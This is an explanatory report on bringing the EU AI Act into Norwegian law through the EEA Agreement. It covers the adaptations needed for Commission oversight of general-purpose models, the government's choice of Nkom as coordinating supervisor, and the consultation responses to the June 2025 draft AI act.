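# The EU AI Act in Norway: EEA Incorporation, the Norwegian AI Bill and the Role of Nkom

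## How the AI Act enters the EEA Agreement

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, but it is not yet law in Norway. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its single market through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (the EEA Agreement). An EU regulation becomes binding in Norway only after the EEA's joint committee has added it to the agreement and the Norwegian parliament, the Storting, has passed an act making it Norwegian law. Neither had happened by mid-November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian register page that tracks the Act's progress, lists no committee decision in its entries up to 16 November 2026. The government opened a public consultation on the EU's latest amendments on 30 October, but this does not change existing Norwegian rules, as Teige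 notes in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (2026). Norwegian companies must still follow the Act when their AI systems are for use in the EU, the news agency NTB reported in Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026).

### The Act and the agreement

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, including the use of AI to manipulate people by exploiting their vulnerabilities, social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), and police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, except in narrow cases such as counter-terrorism. An amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more bans, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

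Among permitted AI systems, the Act regulates high-risk systems most strictly. These are either part of a regulated product or used in a listed field such as hiring, education or critical infrastructure. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must manage foreseeable risks, train the system on good-quality data, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and put it through a conformity assessment before it carries the CE mark. A system in a listed field is exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk and does not profile individuals. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots, which must make clear that the user is dealing with a machine, and to generated content, which must carry a machine-readable mark. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Spell-checkers, image filters and AI in games carry no specific duties.

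The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Their providers must keep technical documentation on training and testing and give information to companies that build the models into other products. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. This division causes much of the trouble for Norway. The heaviest fines, for banned practices, reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

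The EEA Agreement, in force since 1994, extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the three members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) known as the EEA EFTA states. Switzerland, the fourth EFTA member, is not a party. Besides free movement, the agreement covers consumer protection, competition, state aid, public procurement and the environment. It does not cover the customs union, the common agricultural and fisheries policies, foreign and security policy, or justice and home affairs (EFTA, 2025).

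The three states continuously take over new single-market law without a vote on its adoption, but they can try to influence it before it is adopted. Article 99(1) of the agreement obliges the Commission to seek informal advice from their experts, as it does from member states' experts. *How EEA EFTA States can Influence EU Law making* (Baardsen, 2024), a presentation from the EFTA Secretariat, lists the channels, which include non-voting places in the Commission's expert groups and committees, and national experts on secondment. Norway also used the ordinary consultation on the AI Act and sent the Commission a national position on the 2021 proposal.

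### The route into Norwegian law

In Norway, a special committee of the affected ministries first considers whether an EU act is "EEA-relevant", meaning that it falls within the fields the EEA Agreement covers, and whether Norway can accept it. The Commission usually indicates whether it considers a proposal EEA-relevant, but its view is not decisive.

Next, the EEA EFTA states draft a decision for the EEA Joint Committee, where they and the EU decide which laws enter the agreement. The draft may contain adaptation text, which adjusts the act for the three states without rewriting it. If the draft extends an EU act with only technical adjustments, the Commission can agree to it on the EU's behalf. Substantial adaptations need a position from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and take longer. According to the government's list of outstanding acts, Regjeringen.no's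 *Oversikt over vedtatte EU-rettsakter med antatt EØS-relevans* (2025), an act waiting at this stage is either under assessment in the EEA EFTA states or in a draft decision under discussion with the EU.

The Joint Committee decides by consensus, and the EEA EFTA states must take a common position. An objection from Iceland or Liechtenstein can therefore delay a law that Norway wants. Under Article 102 of the agreement, the Committee should act as close as possible to the date the EU adopts the law, so that the rules can apply at the same time in the EU and the EEA EFTA states.

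Many technical acts need little beyond the Committee's decision, but a law like the AI Act also needs the Storting's consent, which Norway's Constitution requires for treaty obligations that call for new legislation. The government therefore makes a reservation under Article 103 of the EEA Agreement, which keeps the decision from binding Norway until the Storting has consented. If the Storting has not consented within six months, the decision applies provisionally unless a state gives notice that it cannot apply it. The responsible ministry announces such a reservation in its EEA note on the AI Act, last updated in December 2024 and available on Europalov, explaining that the Act requires legislative changes and has consequences for budgets and for the organisation of government.

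The last step is national legislation. A regulation applies directly in EU member states, but in Norway the Storting has to pass a provision stating that the regulation, with its EEA adaptations, applies as Norwegian law. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The AI bill that the government sent out for comment in June 2025 uses this method.

The Storting cannot choose which of the regulation's articles to accept. The ministry writes that Norway must take over the regulation "as such", with no changes beyond the adaptation text, and cites Article 7(b) of the EEA Agreement. Its conclusion is right, but it seems to have meant Article 7(a), which covers regulations and contains the words "as such". Article 7(b) covers directives and lets each state choose the form and method.

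The Data Governance Act went through the same process a few years before the AI Act. This EU regulation governs the re-use of protected data held by public bodies and regulates companies that act as intermediaries in data sharing. Norway's special committee for communications found the draft relevant and acceptable on 11 November 2021, before the EU adopted it. The regulation applied in the EU from 24 September 2023. It came before the Joint Committee more than two years later, on 5 December 2025, with an Article 103 reservation, according to Stortinget's *EU-rettsakter som ble behandlet i EØS-komiteen 5. desember 2025*. The Norwegian act followed in 2026.

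The Data Governance Act looked easy to incorporate into the EEA Agreement, since the ministry expected minimal budgetary effects and saw no need for a Norwegian adaptation text. The AI Act needs adaptation on several points, one of which concerns the structure of the EEA itself, so it will probably take longer to incorporate than the Data Governance Act did.

Delays like the AI Act's are common. On 1 October 2025, 615 legal acts were awaiting incorporation after their compliance date in the EU had passed, according to the November progress report of the EEA Joint Committee (2025). The date had passed less than six months earlier for 195 of them and at least six months earlier for the other 420. The comparable figure was 568 in November 2024 and 542 a year earlier, according to the Committee's annual report for 2024 (EEA Joint Committee, 2025). The Committee incorporated 445 acts between January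 and 24 October 2025, so the backlog amounts to over a year's work at that rate.

Most of these acts are minor, but each counts as much as the AI Act in the total. The long delays come from disputes. In November 2025 the Committee was still discussing a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food and a 2014 directive on bank deposit guarantees. The AI Act was not on the list of unresolved issues. In October 2025, 19 Committee decisions were past the six-month period and still waiting for the Storting or its counterparts, a small part of the total.

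### Which parts of the Act belong in the EEA

The Commission did not mark its proposal for the AI Act as EEA-relevant. The Council added the marking in the negotiating position it adopted on 6 December 2022. In autumn 2023, a Norwegian government working group concluded that the Act was EEA-relevant. In its note on Europalov, the ministry adopts that conclusion and calls the Act acceptable.

The conclusion is hard to dispute for most of the Act. The Act rests largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the usual basis for single-market law, and it regulates products that companies sell across borders. Norway also has a commercial interest in sharing the same rules. The ministry says it wants to implement the Act quickly to avoid having different rules from EU countries and to keep Norwegian companies in the European digital market.

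The exceptions follow the limits of the EEA Agreement, which does not cover police and judicial cooperation, border and passport control, or foreign and security policy. The ministry therefore regards the Act's provisions on law enforcement and criminal procedure as outside the Agreement, at least as a starting point. However, Norway takes part in the Schengen area of passport-free travel under a separate agreement, and the ministry planned to examine with the Ministry of Justice whether some of these provisions might apply to Norway under that agreement. Military uses are not at issue because the Act itself exempts them.

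The Act refers to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is not part of the EEA Agreement. The ministry treats this as manageable because the Charter largely corresponds to the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Norway.

The limits of the EEA Agreement cause a drafting problem for Article 74(8), which concerns supervision of high-risk AI systems in law enforcement, border control and the justice system. The ministry reads the article as giving that task to the data protection authority. Someone has to supervise the AI systems that the Norwegian police use, but the EEA Agreement cannot supply the rule on who does so, and the ministry therefore wants adaptation text. Until that text exists, or Norway legislates on its own, it is unclear how much of the Act's protection will cover the police and border authorities.

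### Who would supervise a Norwegian model

The other adaptations concern power over companies. Under Article 75(1), the EU's AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both. Typically, the system is a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. The ministry's note refers to the AI Board, an advisory group of member states, but the text of the article, in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, refers to the AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission, so the article gives the Commission direct authority over companies.

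Articles 88 to 93 make the Commission the sole supervisor of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate the model, and require the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ministry concluded in 2024 that both sets of provisions need adaptation text.

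The need has grown since the ministry's assessment, because Norway now has to fit a stronger central supervisor into the EEA. In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission sought to give the AI Office central oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms and search engines, according to a summary on IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments. The adopted regulation gives the Office new enforcement powers.

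Such a supervisor fits badly into the EEA, which rests on two pillars. In the EU, the Commission enforces the rules and the EU's Court of Justice reviews its decisions. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) and the EFTA Court do the same for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. This arrangement lets the three states share a market with the EU without placing their citizens and companies under institutions in which the states have no vote. It is still official policy on both sides, and the EEA Council (2025), where ministers of the EEA EFTA states meet the EU, stressed its importance in its conclusions.

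If the Commission ordered a Norwegian company's general-purpose model off the Norwegian market, or fined the company for conduct there, a foreign body would be exercising public authority inside Norway, with appeal to a court that has no Norwegian judge. The Constitution allows the Storting to transfer such powers in certain fields, by a three-quarters majority, to an international organisation that Norway belongs to or joins. Transfers that intrude only slightly need just an ordinary majority. ESA, which Norway helped to create, fits these rules better than the Commission does.

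The EEA already has two ways of handling this. The first is to let ESA take the decision, as it has in financial supervision since 2016. Where an EU authority, such as the European Securities and Markets Authority, can bind a company in the EU directly, it sends ESA a draft and ESA adopts the decision that binds the Norwegian company. This preserves the two-pillar structure, though ESA depends on the EU authority for most of the decision's content. The second is to let the Commission decide for the whole EEA. Article 57 of the EEA Agreement does this for large mergers, including those with a Norwegian party, and the Storting accepted it in 1992 by the three-quarters majority.

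Both options have merits for AI models. A general-purpose model is the same product in Oslo and in Berlin, so separate decisions by two supervisors would help nobody, and ESA would need scarce technical staff to test one. These points favour the Commission. But the two pillars exist for intrusive powers such as fines and withdrawal orders, and ESA's decisions would seldom differ from the Commission's if ESA adopted them on the basis of Commission drafts. The financial model therefore looks like the closer fit. The ministry states no preferred solution in the public part of its note and has withheld some of its assessment. Norway was still negotiating the adaptations with the EU in August 2026.

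### Norway's place in the EU's AI bodies

Norway has taken part in the EU's cooperation on AI supervision from the start, without waiting for the AI Act to be incorporated into the EEA Agreement. The rules of procedure adopted by the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) give Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway observer status in the Board and all its sub-groups. This status does not come from the Act itself, which provides for a Board of one representative per member state, with the European Data Protection Supervisor as an observer (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 65*).

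Observers may join the discussion and offer expertise but may not vote. If members ask beforehand, the chair can exclude observers from single agenda items or a whole meeting, and those excluded receive redacted minutes. The member states can also change the rules by a two-thirds majority, and in March 2025 they set up a sub-group to review them. The Board's presidency announced in June 2026 that Moldova, which is outside the EEA, had also received observer status, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

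Norway has used its observer access to the AI Board. The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the first meeting, on 10 September 2024, lists the Norwegian digitalisation ministry among the permanent observers. Norway also attended the third meeting, and the minutes, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), indicate what observers hear. The AI Office went through its guidelines on prohibited practices, the draft code of practice for general-purpose models and the plans for classifying high-risk systems, and its safety team gave a technical briefing. The Commission's page about the Board, which lists meetings up to 18 November 2026, still describes the EEA EFTA states as observers.

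The sub-groups may matter more in daily work. One of them coordinates how national market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems and can order corrections, enforce the Act. Its full members are authorities that member states have designated under the Act. Nkom, the communications authority that the Norwegian government has chosen as coordinating supervisor, can follow that work only as an observer for now.

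No country has a seat on the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 experts in its call for applicants and appoints them in a personal capacity. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, so it has no members either. Norway can reach the Office through the Board's meetings and general EEA channels, such as seconded experts.

Data protection offers a precedent for a firmer position. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entered the EEA Agreement in 2018, the Joint Committee's adaptation text gave the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, Datatilsynet, a place on the European Data Protection Board. Datatilsynet cannot vote or hold the chair, but it otherwise takes part on the same terms as the EU authorities, and the Board records Datatilsynet's position separately. Because EEA law grants this place, the EU members cannot remove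 it by amending the Board's rules of procedure. The lack of a vote also matters more than it would on the AI Board, since the data protection board can settle cross-border disputes with binding decisions and the AI Board only gives advice.

The public record does not show whether Norway is asking for the same in AI. The published part of the ministry's note contains no request about the AI Board, the scientific panel or the AI Office. According to Stortinget, Norway did make such a request under the Data Governance Act, telling the EU that the EFTA states need to take part in the act's expert board, the European Data Innovation Board, on an equal footing with the member states.

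## Why Nkom was chosen, and who else supervises AI

The AI Act lets each country organise its own supervision within limits. A country needs at least one market surveillance authority, at least one authority that approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test systems under official guidance. One of the surveillance authorities must also be the country's single point of contact with the EU. In 2023 an inter-ministerial working group recommended that Norway study how best to organise this supervision. In 2024 the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (DFD) assigned the study to DFØ, the government's agency for public management.

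DFØ's *Governance structure for the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) starts from a two-tier model. Existing supervisors would check AI in their own sectors, while one authority would coordinate them, represent Norway in the EU and supervise areas that nobody else covered. DFØ compared four candidates for the coordinating role: a new body, Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) and Nkom. It assessed each on fit with the Act's purposes, independence from ministers, conflicts with other tasks, expertise, cost and flexibility, and found none ideal.

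DFØ expected guidance to take up most of the coordinator's time in the first years. It still treated supervision as the core of the role, which favoured agencies that already inspect products.

### The four candidates

DFØ rejected the idea of a new authority as too slow and expensive. A new authority would have had the clearest role. DFØ observed that existing agencies tend to put their own sector's work ahead of coordination, which a purpose-built body could avoid. But it would have to recruit scarce experts and pay for its own administration before anyone knew how much work there would be, and choosing its location would be politically difficult. The working group had also advised building on an existing body.

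Datatilsynet had long experience of supervision and of EU law, and had run a sandbox for AI projects since 2021. But it had little experience with product safety and only about 60 full-time posts, and its annual report for 2023 described a chronic lack of resources. People DFØ interviewed in industry, the health sector and other public bodies also doubted that an agency known for defending privacy would give enough weight to innovation or public health. DFØ did not say these doubts were justified, but its other objection was that they could undermine Datatilsynet's standing with the companies it supervised.

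The argument about trust is weaker than the one about staff and experience. As DFØ itself pointed out, the AI Act names data protection authorities as possible supervisors of AI in policing, border control and the courts, so the EU's legislators saw no conflict that would disqualify those authorities in these areas.

Digdir had about 380 employees and more AI expertise than most government agencies. However, it runs digital services that the whole public sector uses, and these will probably contain AI, so as coordinator it would itself be subject to supervision. Digdir must also promote digitalisation, and its only supervisory unit checks that websites and other digital services are accessible to everyone. Denmark gave the role to its own digitalisation agency despite a similar conflict, but that agency already had wider supervisory duties.

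DFØ recommended Nkom because Nkom already supervises products under the EU framework for product legislation that the AI Act builds on. Nkom regulates post and telecommunications, and it checks that radio and network equipment on the Norwegian market has the required conformity assessment, documentation and labelling. DFØ therefore thought Nkom could start supervising AI almost at once, while Datatilsynet and Digdir would first have to acquire the skills.

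Nkom had weaknesses too. It knew little about the municipalities and other organisations that use AI, and had limited experience with sandboxes. About 90 per cent of its 170 employees worked in Lillesand, a small town on the south coast, where recruiting specialists might take longer. It had just taken on the supervision of data centres and was also a candidate to coordinate the EU's Digital Services Act. Fees from the companies it regulates pay for most of its work, and DFØ doubted that the state could fairly charge every organisation covered by the AI Act in the same way.

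Because of this uncertainty, DFØ advised the government to reassess the structure after three to five years and consider whether to gather AI supervision, and possibly other supervision under EU law, in one place.

### The decision of March 2025

The government followed the main recommendation on 26 March 2025, naming Nkom as national coordinating supervisor and single point of contact in the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). It also gave roles to Norsk akkreditering and AI Norway.

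Under the AI Act, an independent "notified body" must check and certify some high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, assesses whether these bodies are competent and continues to monitor them. Under DFØ's proposal, which the ministry adopted, the authority for the sector then designates the body and registers it with the EU. Norway already does this for pressure equipment, where the Directorate for Civil Protection designates bodies based on a certificate from Norsk akkreditering.

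AI Norway (KI Norge), a unit within Digdir, promotes and advises on responsible use of AI. It also hosts the Act's regulatory sandbox, which should help start-ups and smaller companies especially. DFØ had wanted Digdir, Nkom and Datatilsynet to run the sandbox as a joint project. The government kept the cooperation but placed the sandbox in Digdir. Digdir therefore received a large part of the work, although DFØ had found it unsuitable as supervisor.

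The three agencies then had to agree on how to divide their responsibilities. DFD's *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), a letter of 27 June, gave Datatilsynet two assignments that Digdir and Nkom also received. Digdir was to lead the planning of the sandbox, and Nkom was to lead the work on dividing up guidance. Final proposals on both were due by 14 November 2025. Nkom would be the guidance authority on the AI Act, AI Norway would advise on responsible innovation and use, and Datatilsynet would continue to advise on data protection. Datatilsynet was also to join sandbox projects that process personal data and monitor that processing.

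Datatilsynet's existing sandbox gives some idea of the cost and the difficulties. Five ministries together contributed NOK 7 million to it in 2023. An evaluation that year found good results but too little technical expertise, according to DFØ. Nav, the labour and welfare administration, has found sandbox projects hard to get into and demanding to take part in. In its *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), Nav therefore proposes a fast track for smaller systems. It also warns that answers from the first projects could become precedent while the authorities are still learning how to interpret the Act. Digi.no reported in August 2026 that Karianne Tung, then digitalisation minister, had launched AI Norway in June.

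### Who would supervise which system

In its summer 2025 consultation on the AI bill, the government proposed dividing supervision by sector. The table follows the account in Nkom's consultation response (2025).

| High-risk AI system | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|
| Part of a product with its own EU safety rules, such as machinery, toys, lifts or medical devices (Annex I, section A) | The authority that already supervises the product |
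| Used in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice or democratic processes, including biometric systems in these fields (Annex III) | Datatilsynet, so far as these rules apply in the EEA |
| Supplied or used by regulated financial institutions | Finanstilsynet, the financial supervisor |
| Used in the other Annex III fields, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, and essential private and public services | Nkom |

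Nkom would supervise a tool that ranks job applicants, because the tool belongs to the employment field. Finanstilsynet would supervise a bank's credit-scoring system. If the bank used the ranking tool to hire staff, Nkom would still supervise that tool, because the Act assigns financial supervisors only the systems directly connected with financial services. The Norwegian Building Authority, which already supervises lifts, would supervise an AI safety component in a lift.

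Datatilsynet would supervise police software that recognises faces in recorded video, but only if that part of the Act applies in Norway despite the limits of the EEA Agreement.

DFØ counts at least 12 existing supervisors that would get new duties, including the authorities for the environment, shipping, railways, medical products and the offshore industry.

The division does not fit well with the reasons for choosing Nkom. DFØ recommended it for its experience with product safety, but most regulated products would stay with other authorities. Nkom would directly supervise AI in hiring, schools and welfare, where it has little experience. DFØ had not examined how to divide the Annex III fields and advised the government to study that separately. Its reasoning still partly holds, because the Act sets the same kinds of requirements for hiring tools as for lift components, including risk management,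 documentation and conformity assessment. Nkom knows how to check these requirements but would need help judging whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

Some of that help could come from bodies that protect fundamental rights. Article 77 of the Act lets such bodies, if the state has put them on a list, obtain documentation about high-risk systems. Forbrukerrådet's *Nasjonal implementering av KI-forordningen* (2025), the Consumer Council's response, calls for the list to include the Consumer Authority, Datatilsynet and the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud. The ministry had mentioned the first two as examples. In Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet's *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025), the Ombud welcomes the law but fears that supervision will be too weak, because the Act relies heavily on companies regulating and certifying themselves.

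### Nkom's doubts and the case for sector supervisors

Nkom accepted the coordinating role but questioned parts of the supervisory structure. The Act requires every market surveillance authority to have enough permanent staff who understand AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards. Nkom doubted that it was realistic or efficient to build this expertise in many agencies, which might compete for the same specialists. It suggested concentrating somewhat more of the expertise in Nkom, especially at the start.

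Nkom also warned that coordination would be hard in practice if the other supervisors lacked the capacity or competence to do their part. However the government divided supervision, both Nkom and the sector authorities would need enough money and staff.

DFØ's interviews give Nkom's concern some support, although Nkom has an interest in the matter because it is asking for more responsibility and money. Several supervisory authorities whose laws do not single out any technology told DFØ that they saw little point in building up AI expertise, at least in the short term. To address this, DFØ had suggested either a pool of experts at the coordinating authority, which others could pay to use, or framework agreements for buying outside expertise.

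The argument for sector supervisors is that they know their field. Nkom acknowledged that an established supervisor has legitimacy in its industry, which can improve compliance and dialogue. It therefore understood the ministry's choice of sector supervisors for Annex I products, though it was open to a more central model if the sector authorities wanted one. Nkom asked for a closer assessment for its own Annex III fields in light of the other responses.

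The Labour Inspection Authority is the obvious alternative to Nkom for supervising AI in working life. According to *Juss og rettssikkerhet. Fra regulering til etterlevelse*, the response from the Norwegian lawyers' association Juristforbundet, DFØ had named it as a possible supervisor of AI in the labour market, and the union Styrke wanted it to have a clear role. An inspector who knows employment law may spot an unfair hiring process more easily than a telecoms engineer would. But giving every Annex III field its own supervisor would worsen the shortage of experts that worries Nkom.

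The union Parat was the most critical of Nkom's role. It questioned giving Nkom the task alone and proposed a dedicated "algorithm supervisor", according to Juristforbundet. Such a body could develop deeper expertise than an agency with Nkom's broad mandate, but it would also involve the cost and delay that led DFØ to reject a new authority.

Juristforbundet supported Nkom as coordinator but was unsure that Nkom could handle all its tasks, given its resources and a changed threat situation. It asked the government to map the supervisors' resources, including their access to lawyers who understand technology, and to consider alternative models before putting the bill to the Storting. It thought a single supervisor for all digital regulation might work best in the longer term. A government-appointed committee on the re-use of public data had recommended in 2024 that the government consider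 such a body.

Nav supported the choice of Nkom but feared that a dozen supervisors would interpret the Act differently. It asked the ministry to consider letting Nkom instruct the others and settle doubtful cases. However, this would let an agency under one ministry give orders to agencies under several others, which goes against the Norwegian tradition of each minister answering for a sector. Nav has a direct stake because it may develop systems that assess people's right to benefits, and Nkom would supervise those. Nav also wanted a fixed date for evaluating the structure, to ensure that the reassessment DFØ had advised would take place.

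Others had fewer reservations. The technology industry body behind TEK Norge's *Høringssvar* backed Nkom as coordinator, as did the radiation protection authority, DSA (2025).

Nkom's most concrete objection concerned the designation of notified bodies. Under the proposal, an organisation that wanted to certify AI systems in several sectors would have to apply to several authorities. Norway already has this problem on a smaller scale under the EU directive on electromagnetic compatibility, where two authorities share the task. Applicants apply to both and then report to both every year, and both authorities process the documents and register the result. The AI Act covers many more sectors. Nkom proposed a single designating authority for the whole Act, since Norsk akkreditering does the technical assessment and the remaining work is only administrative. This seems sensible, and the sector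 authorities would lose little.

### Independence and appeals

Nkom is an ordinary agency under DFD, which can instruct it in most matters. The AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to work independently, impartially and without bias. The ministry considered this rule sufficient without a further guarantee in the Norwegian act. Nkom, Nav and Juristforbundet agreed.

In 2024, DFØ argued that the AI supervisor should be moderately independent. It said ministers should stay out of individual cases but might need to redirect supervision as the technology changes. The law bars ministers from instructing Datatilsynet on data protection cases, which DFØ considered more independence than the AI Act requires.

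Juristforbundet added that independence means little if a supervisor lacks the staff and skills to do its job. DFD controls Nkom's budget and is also responsible for AI Norway, which promotes the use of AI. Nkom may have to act against a system from Digdir, another agency under the same ministry. Rules against interference in individual cases would help, but they do not determine how much funding Nkom gets.

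The ministry changed course most clearly on appeals. In Norway, an appeal against an agency's decision usually goes to the body above it, often a ministry. DFØ found no requirement in the AI Act for a politically independent appeal body, and proposed that each supervisor keep its existing arrangement. Appeals against Nkom's decisions could then have gone to DFD. In the 2025 consultation, the ministry concluded that the requirement of independence rules this out, and Nkom, Nav and Juristforbundet supported this conclusion.

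The ministry left open who should hear the appeals instead. It proposed a power to decide this by regulation and mentioned a new appeals board for electronic communications as one possibility. DFØ had suggested the same board, which was already planned because EU telecoms law requires independent appeals. The board would need money to build AI expertise, but other appeal bodies could then send it difficult cases or borrow its experts.

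Nav objected that the board resembles arbitration and handles only complaints from consumers and very small companies. That sounds more like a body for customer disputes than the one DFØ had in mind, which would review Nkom's own decisions. Nav was also concerned that the Act allows many kinds of appeal and that a body able to handle them would cost more, which applies to any board. The other supervisors would keep their existing arrangements for now, so companies would take similar AI disputes to different bodies depending on who supervised them.

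### What Nkom has done so far

Nkom's work so far has been preparatory, because it cannot enforce the AI Act without a Norwegian act. DFD's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 2 2025* (2025) restates that one of Nkom's main priorities for that year was to help prepare new rules on digital services, data and AI. Nkom also leads the work on guidance roles and can follow cooperation between the EU's market surveillance authorities as an observer. Once the Norwegian act is in force, Nkom plans to focus on guidance before it turns to fines. Nkom's *Internett i Norge* (2026) already describes the authority as coordinating supervisor and point of contact.

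Nkom's budget has grown, but the published totals do not separate AI from its other work. Its operating allocation rose about 7 per cent, from NOK 282.2 million for 2025 (DFD, *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 6 for 2025*, 2025) to NOK 302.3 million for 2026 after a mid-year revision (DFD, 2026). The letter announcing the revision has headings on data centres, local radio and the emergency network, among others, but none on AI. The two main goals in DFD's *Tildelingsbrev 2026*, Nkom's annual letter of instructions, concern post and electronic communications.

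Datatilsynet, which would supervise the most sensitive systems, is also under pressure. Mehammer (2026) reports in *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet* that nearly half the complaints the agency received in December 2025 were wholly or partly AI-generated. These complaints are easier to write but not necessarily to process, and they leave it less time for other tasks.

The governance structure for the AI Act may still change. In June 2026, DFD gave DFØ a new assignment, a "closer assessment" of that structure (DFD, *Vedlegg 1 til supplerende tildelingsbrev 3 til DFØ 2026*, 2026). This may be the study of the Annex III fields that DFØ had left for later and that Nkom requested in 2025. It can hardly be the reassessment based on experience that DFØ had recommended, because it came less than two years after DFØ's first report and before any Norwegian authority had used the Act's powers.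 The responsible minister has also changed. *Regjeringen tar til orde for «ansvarlege» KI-kutt i staten* (Rognsvåg, 2026) shows that Torgeir Micaelsen held the post by October 2026.

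## The draft Norwegian AI act of June 2025 and the responses to it

Nkom and the other supervisors would get their powers from the AI bill, which DFD sent out for comment on 30 June 2025 with a deadline of 30 September. One provision of the short bill makes the AI Act apply as Norwegian law. The others settle matters that the Act leaves to each country or let the government issue more detailed regulations later. According to Legeforeningen's *Høring* (2025), a letter from the Norwegian Medical Association to its branches, DFD asked for views on eight points in particular: the division of supervision, the supervisors' independence, coercive fines, fines on public bodies, a time limit on fines, criminal penalties, the act's geographical scope and Norwegian terminology.

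Norway incorporated the GDPR in the same way. In *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the national human rights institution, Norges institusjon for menneskerettigheter (NIM), thinks this worked well and supports a short act again. Nav supports the open powers to issue regulations, because the government can fill in the details as it gains experience. The drawback of a short act is that companies will not find their duties in it and will have to read the EU regulation, which has 113 articles.

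### What Norway can decide for itself

DFD wrote that the AI Act leaves limited room for national adaptations. Norway cannot change the risk categories or add to the requirements a system must meet before sale. It can choose its supervisory authorities, organise appeals and decide to what extent public bodies can be fined. The Act also allows national rules that give workers better protection when employers use AI, and stricter limits on remote biometric identification.

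Arnesen, Baste, Esayas and colleagues (2025), legal researchers at the University of Oslo, think Norway has more room than this. In their view, the Act does not stop a country from restricting the use of AI in particular sectors or from extending the rights of people whom AI decisions affect, and Italy has already used this room. They would have liked DFD's paper to assess these options. Tekna (2025), a union for scientists and engineers, wanted Norway to strengthen the law in areas such as democracy and workers' rights.

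TEK Norge, by contrast, wanted Norwegian law to mirror the AI Act without additions. It argued that separate rules would raise costs for companies in a small, open economy and make Norway less attractive to investors. It also wanted Norwegian guidance only to clarify the EU's criteria. The argument is strongest for product requirements, which Norway cannot change anyway. A Norwegian limit on how someone may use a system would not force a developer to build a different product for the EU, although it could close part of the Norwegian market to that developer.

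TEK Norge also asked for the Act to apply in Norway from the same dates as in the EU. This was already partly impossible, because the Act's bans had applied in the EU since February 2025.

A larger choice is whether to adopt the provisions that DFD considers outside the EEA Agreement where they apply to the police. They include the bans on predicting from a profile whether someone will commit a crime and on real-time facial recognition in public places. Datatilsynet recommended adopting the whole Act, including these provisions (MLex, 2025). It argued that people in Norway would otherwise have weaker legal protection than people in the EU. NIM agreed that people in Norway should be able to expect the same caution from the police as people in the EU, and noted that DFD's approach in these areas was generally as strict as the Act's or stricter.

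DFD was open to adopting the police rules voluntarily, but the draft did not clearly provide for this. Arnesen and colleagues proposed an explicit power to adopt them by regulation. They also questioned DFD's brief statement that justice and home affairs are not part of EEA cooperation. They pointed out that "law enforcement" has unclear limits and that some ordinary administrative agencies may believe they engage in it. Full adoption would avoid the need to draw that line, which is a practical argument for Datatilsynet's position.

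### Fines and other sanctions

Under the AI Act, fines for companies can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. DFD proposed letting supervisors fine public bodies too, because unlawful use of AI by public authorities can seriously harm people's fundamental rights. The maximum fines for public bodies would be fixed amounts rather than percentages of turnover, according to Legeforeningen's *Høringsuttalelse* (2025). Nkom, NIM, Nav and Juristforbundet supported the proposal.

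TEK Norge accepted the principle but worried about the incentives. A municipality earns nothing from a successful AI project, while a failed one could lead to a fine that takes money from core services and to press coverage that ends careers. Managers might therefore avoid AI even where it would improve services. TEK Norge wanted supervisors to consider a public body's finances and purpose when setting a fine, and to put more weight on learning.

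The concern is reasonable, but the €35 million that TEK Norge cites is the maximum fine for banned practices. The maximum for mistakes with an ordinary high-risk system is €15 million, and the Act already requires authorities to consider the offender's size. Fines on public bodies would not be new either, since Datatilsynet can already impose them for breaches of the GDPR.

DFD left open whether to set a time limit on the power to impose fines. TEK Norge proposed five years from the end of the breach, the same limit as in the Norwegian Personal Data Act. Juristforbundet also wanted five years, according to its summary *Fra forordning til etterlevelse*, while Tekna wanted a long limit. Nkom saw a conflict between predictability for companies and protection for the public. Some breaches can cause irreversible harm, which could justify no limit for them, but a limit also gives supervisors a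 reason to act promptly. Nkom asked DFD to coordinate the limit with other digital legislation.

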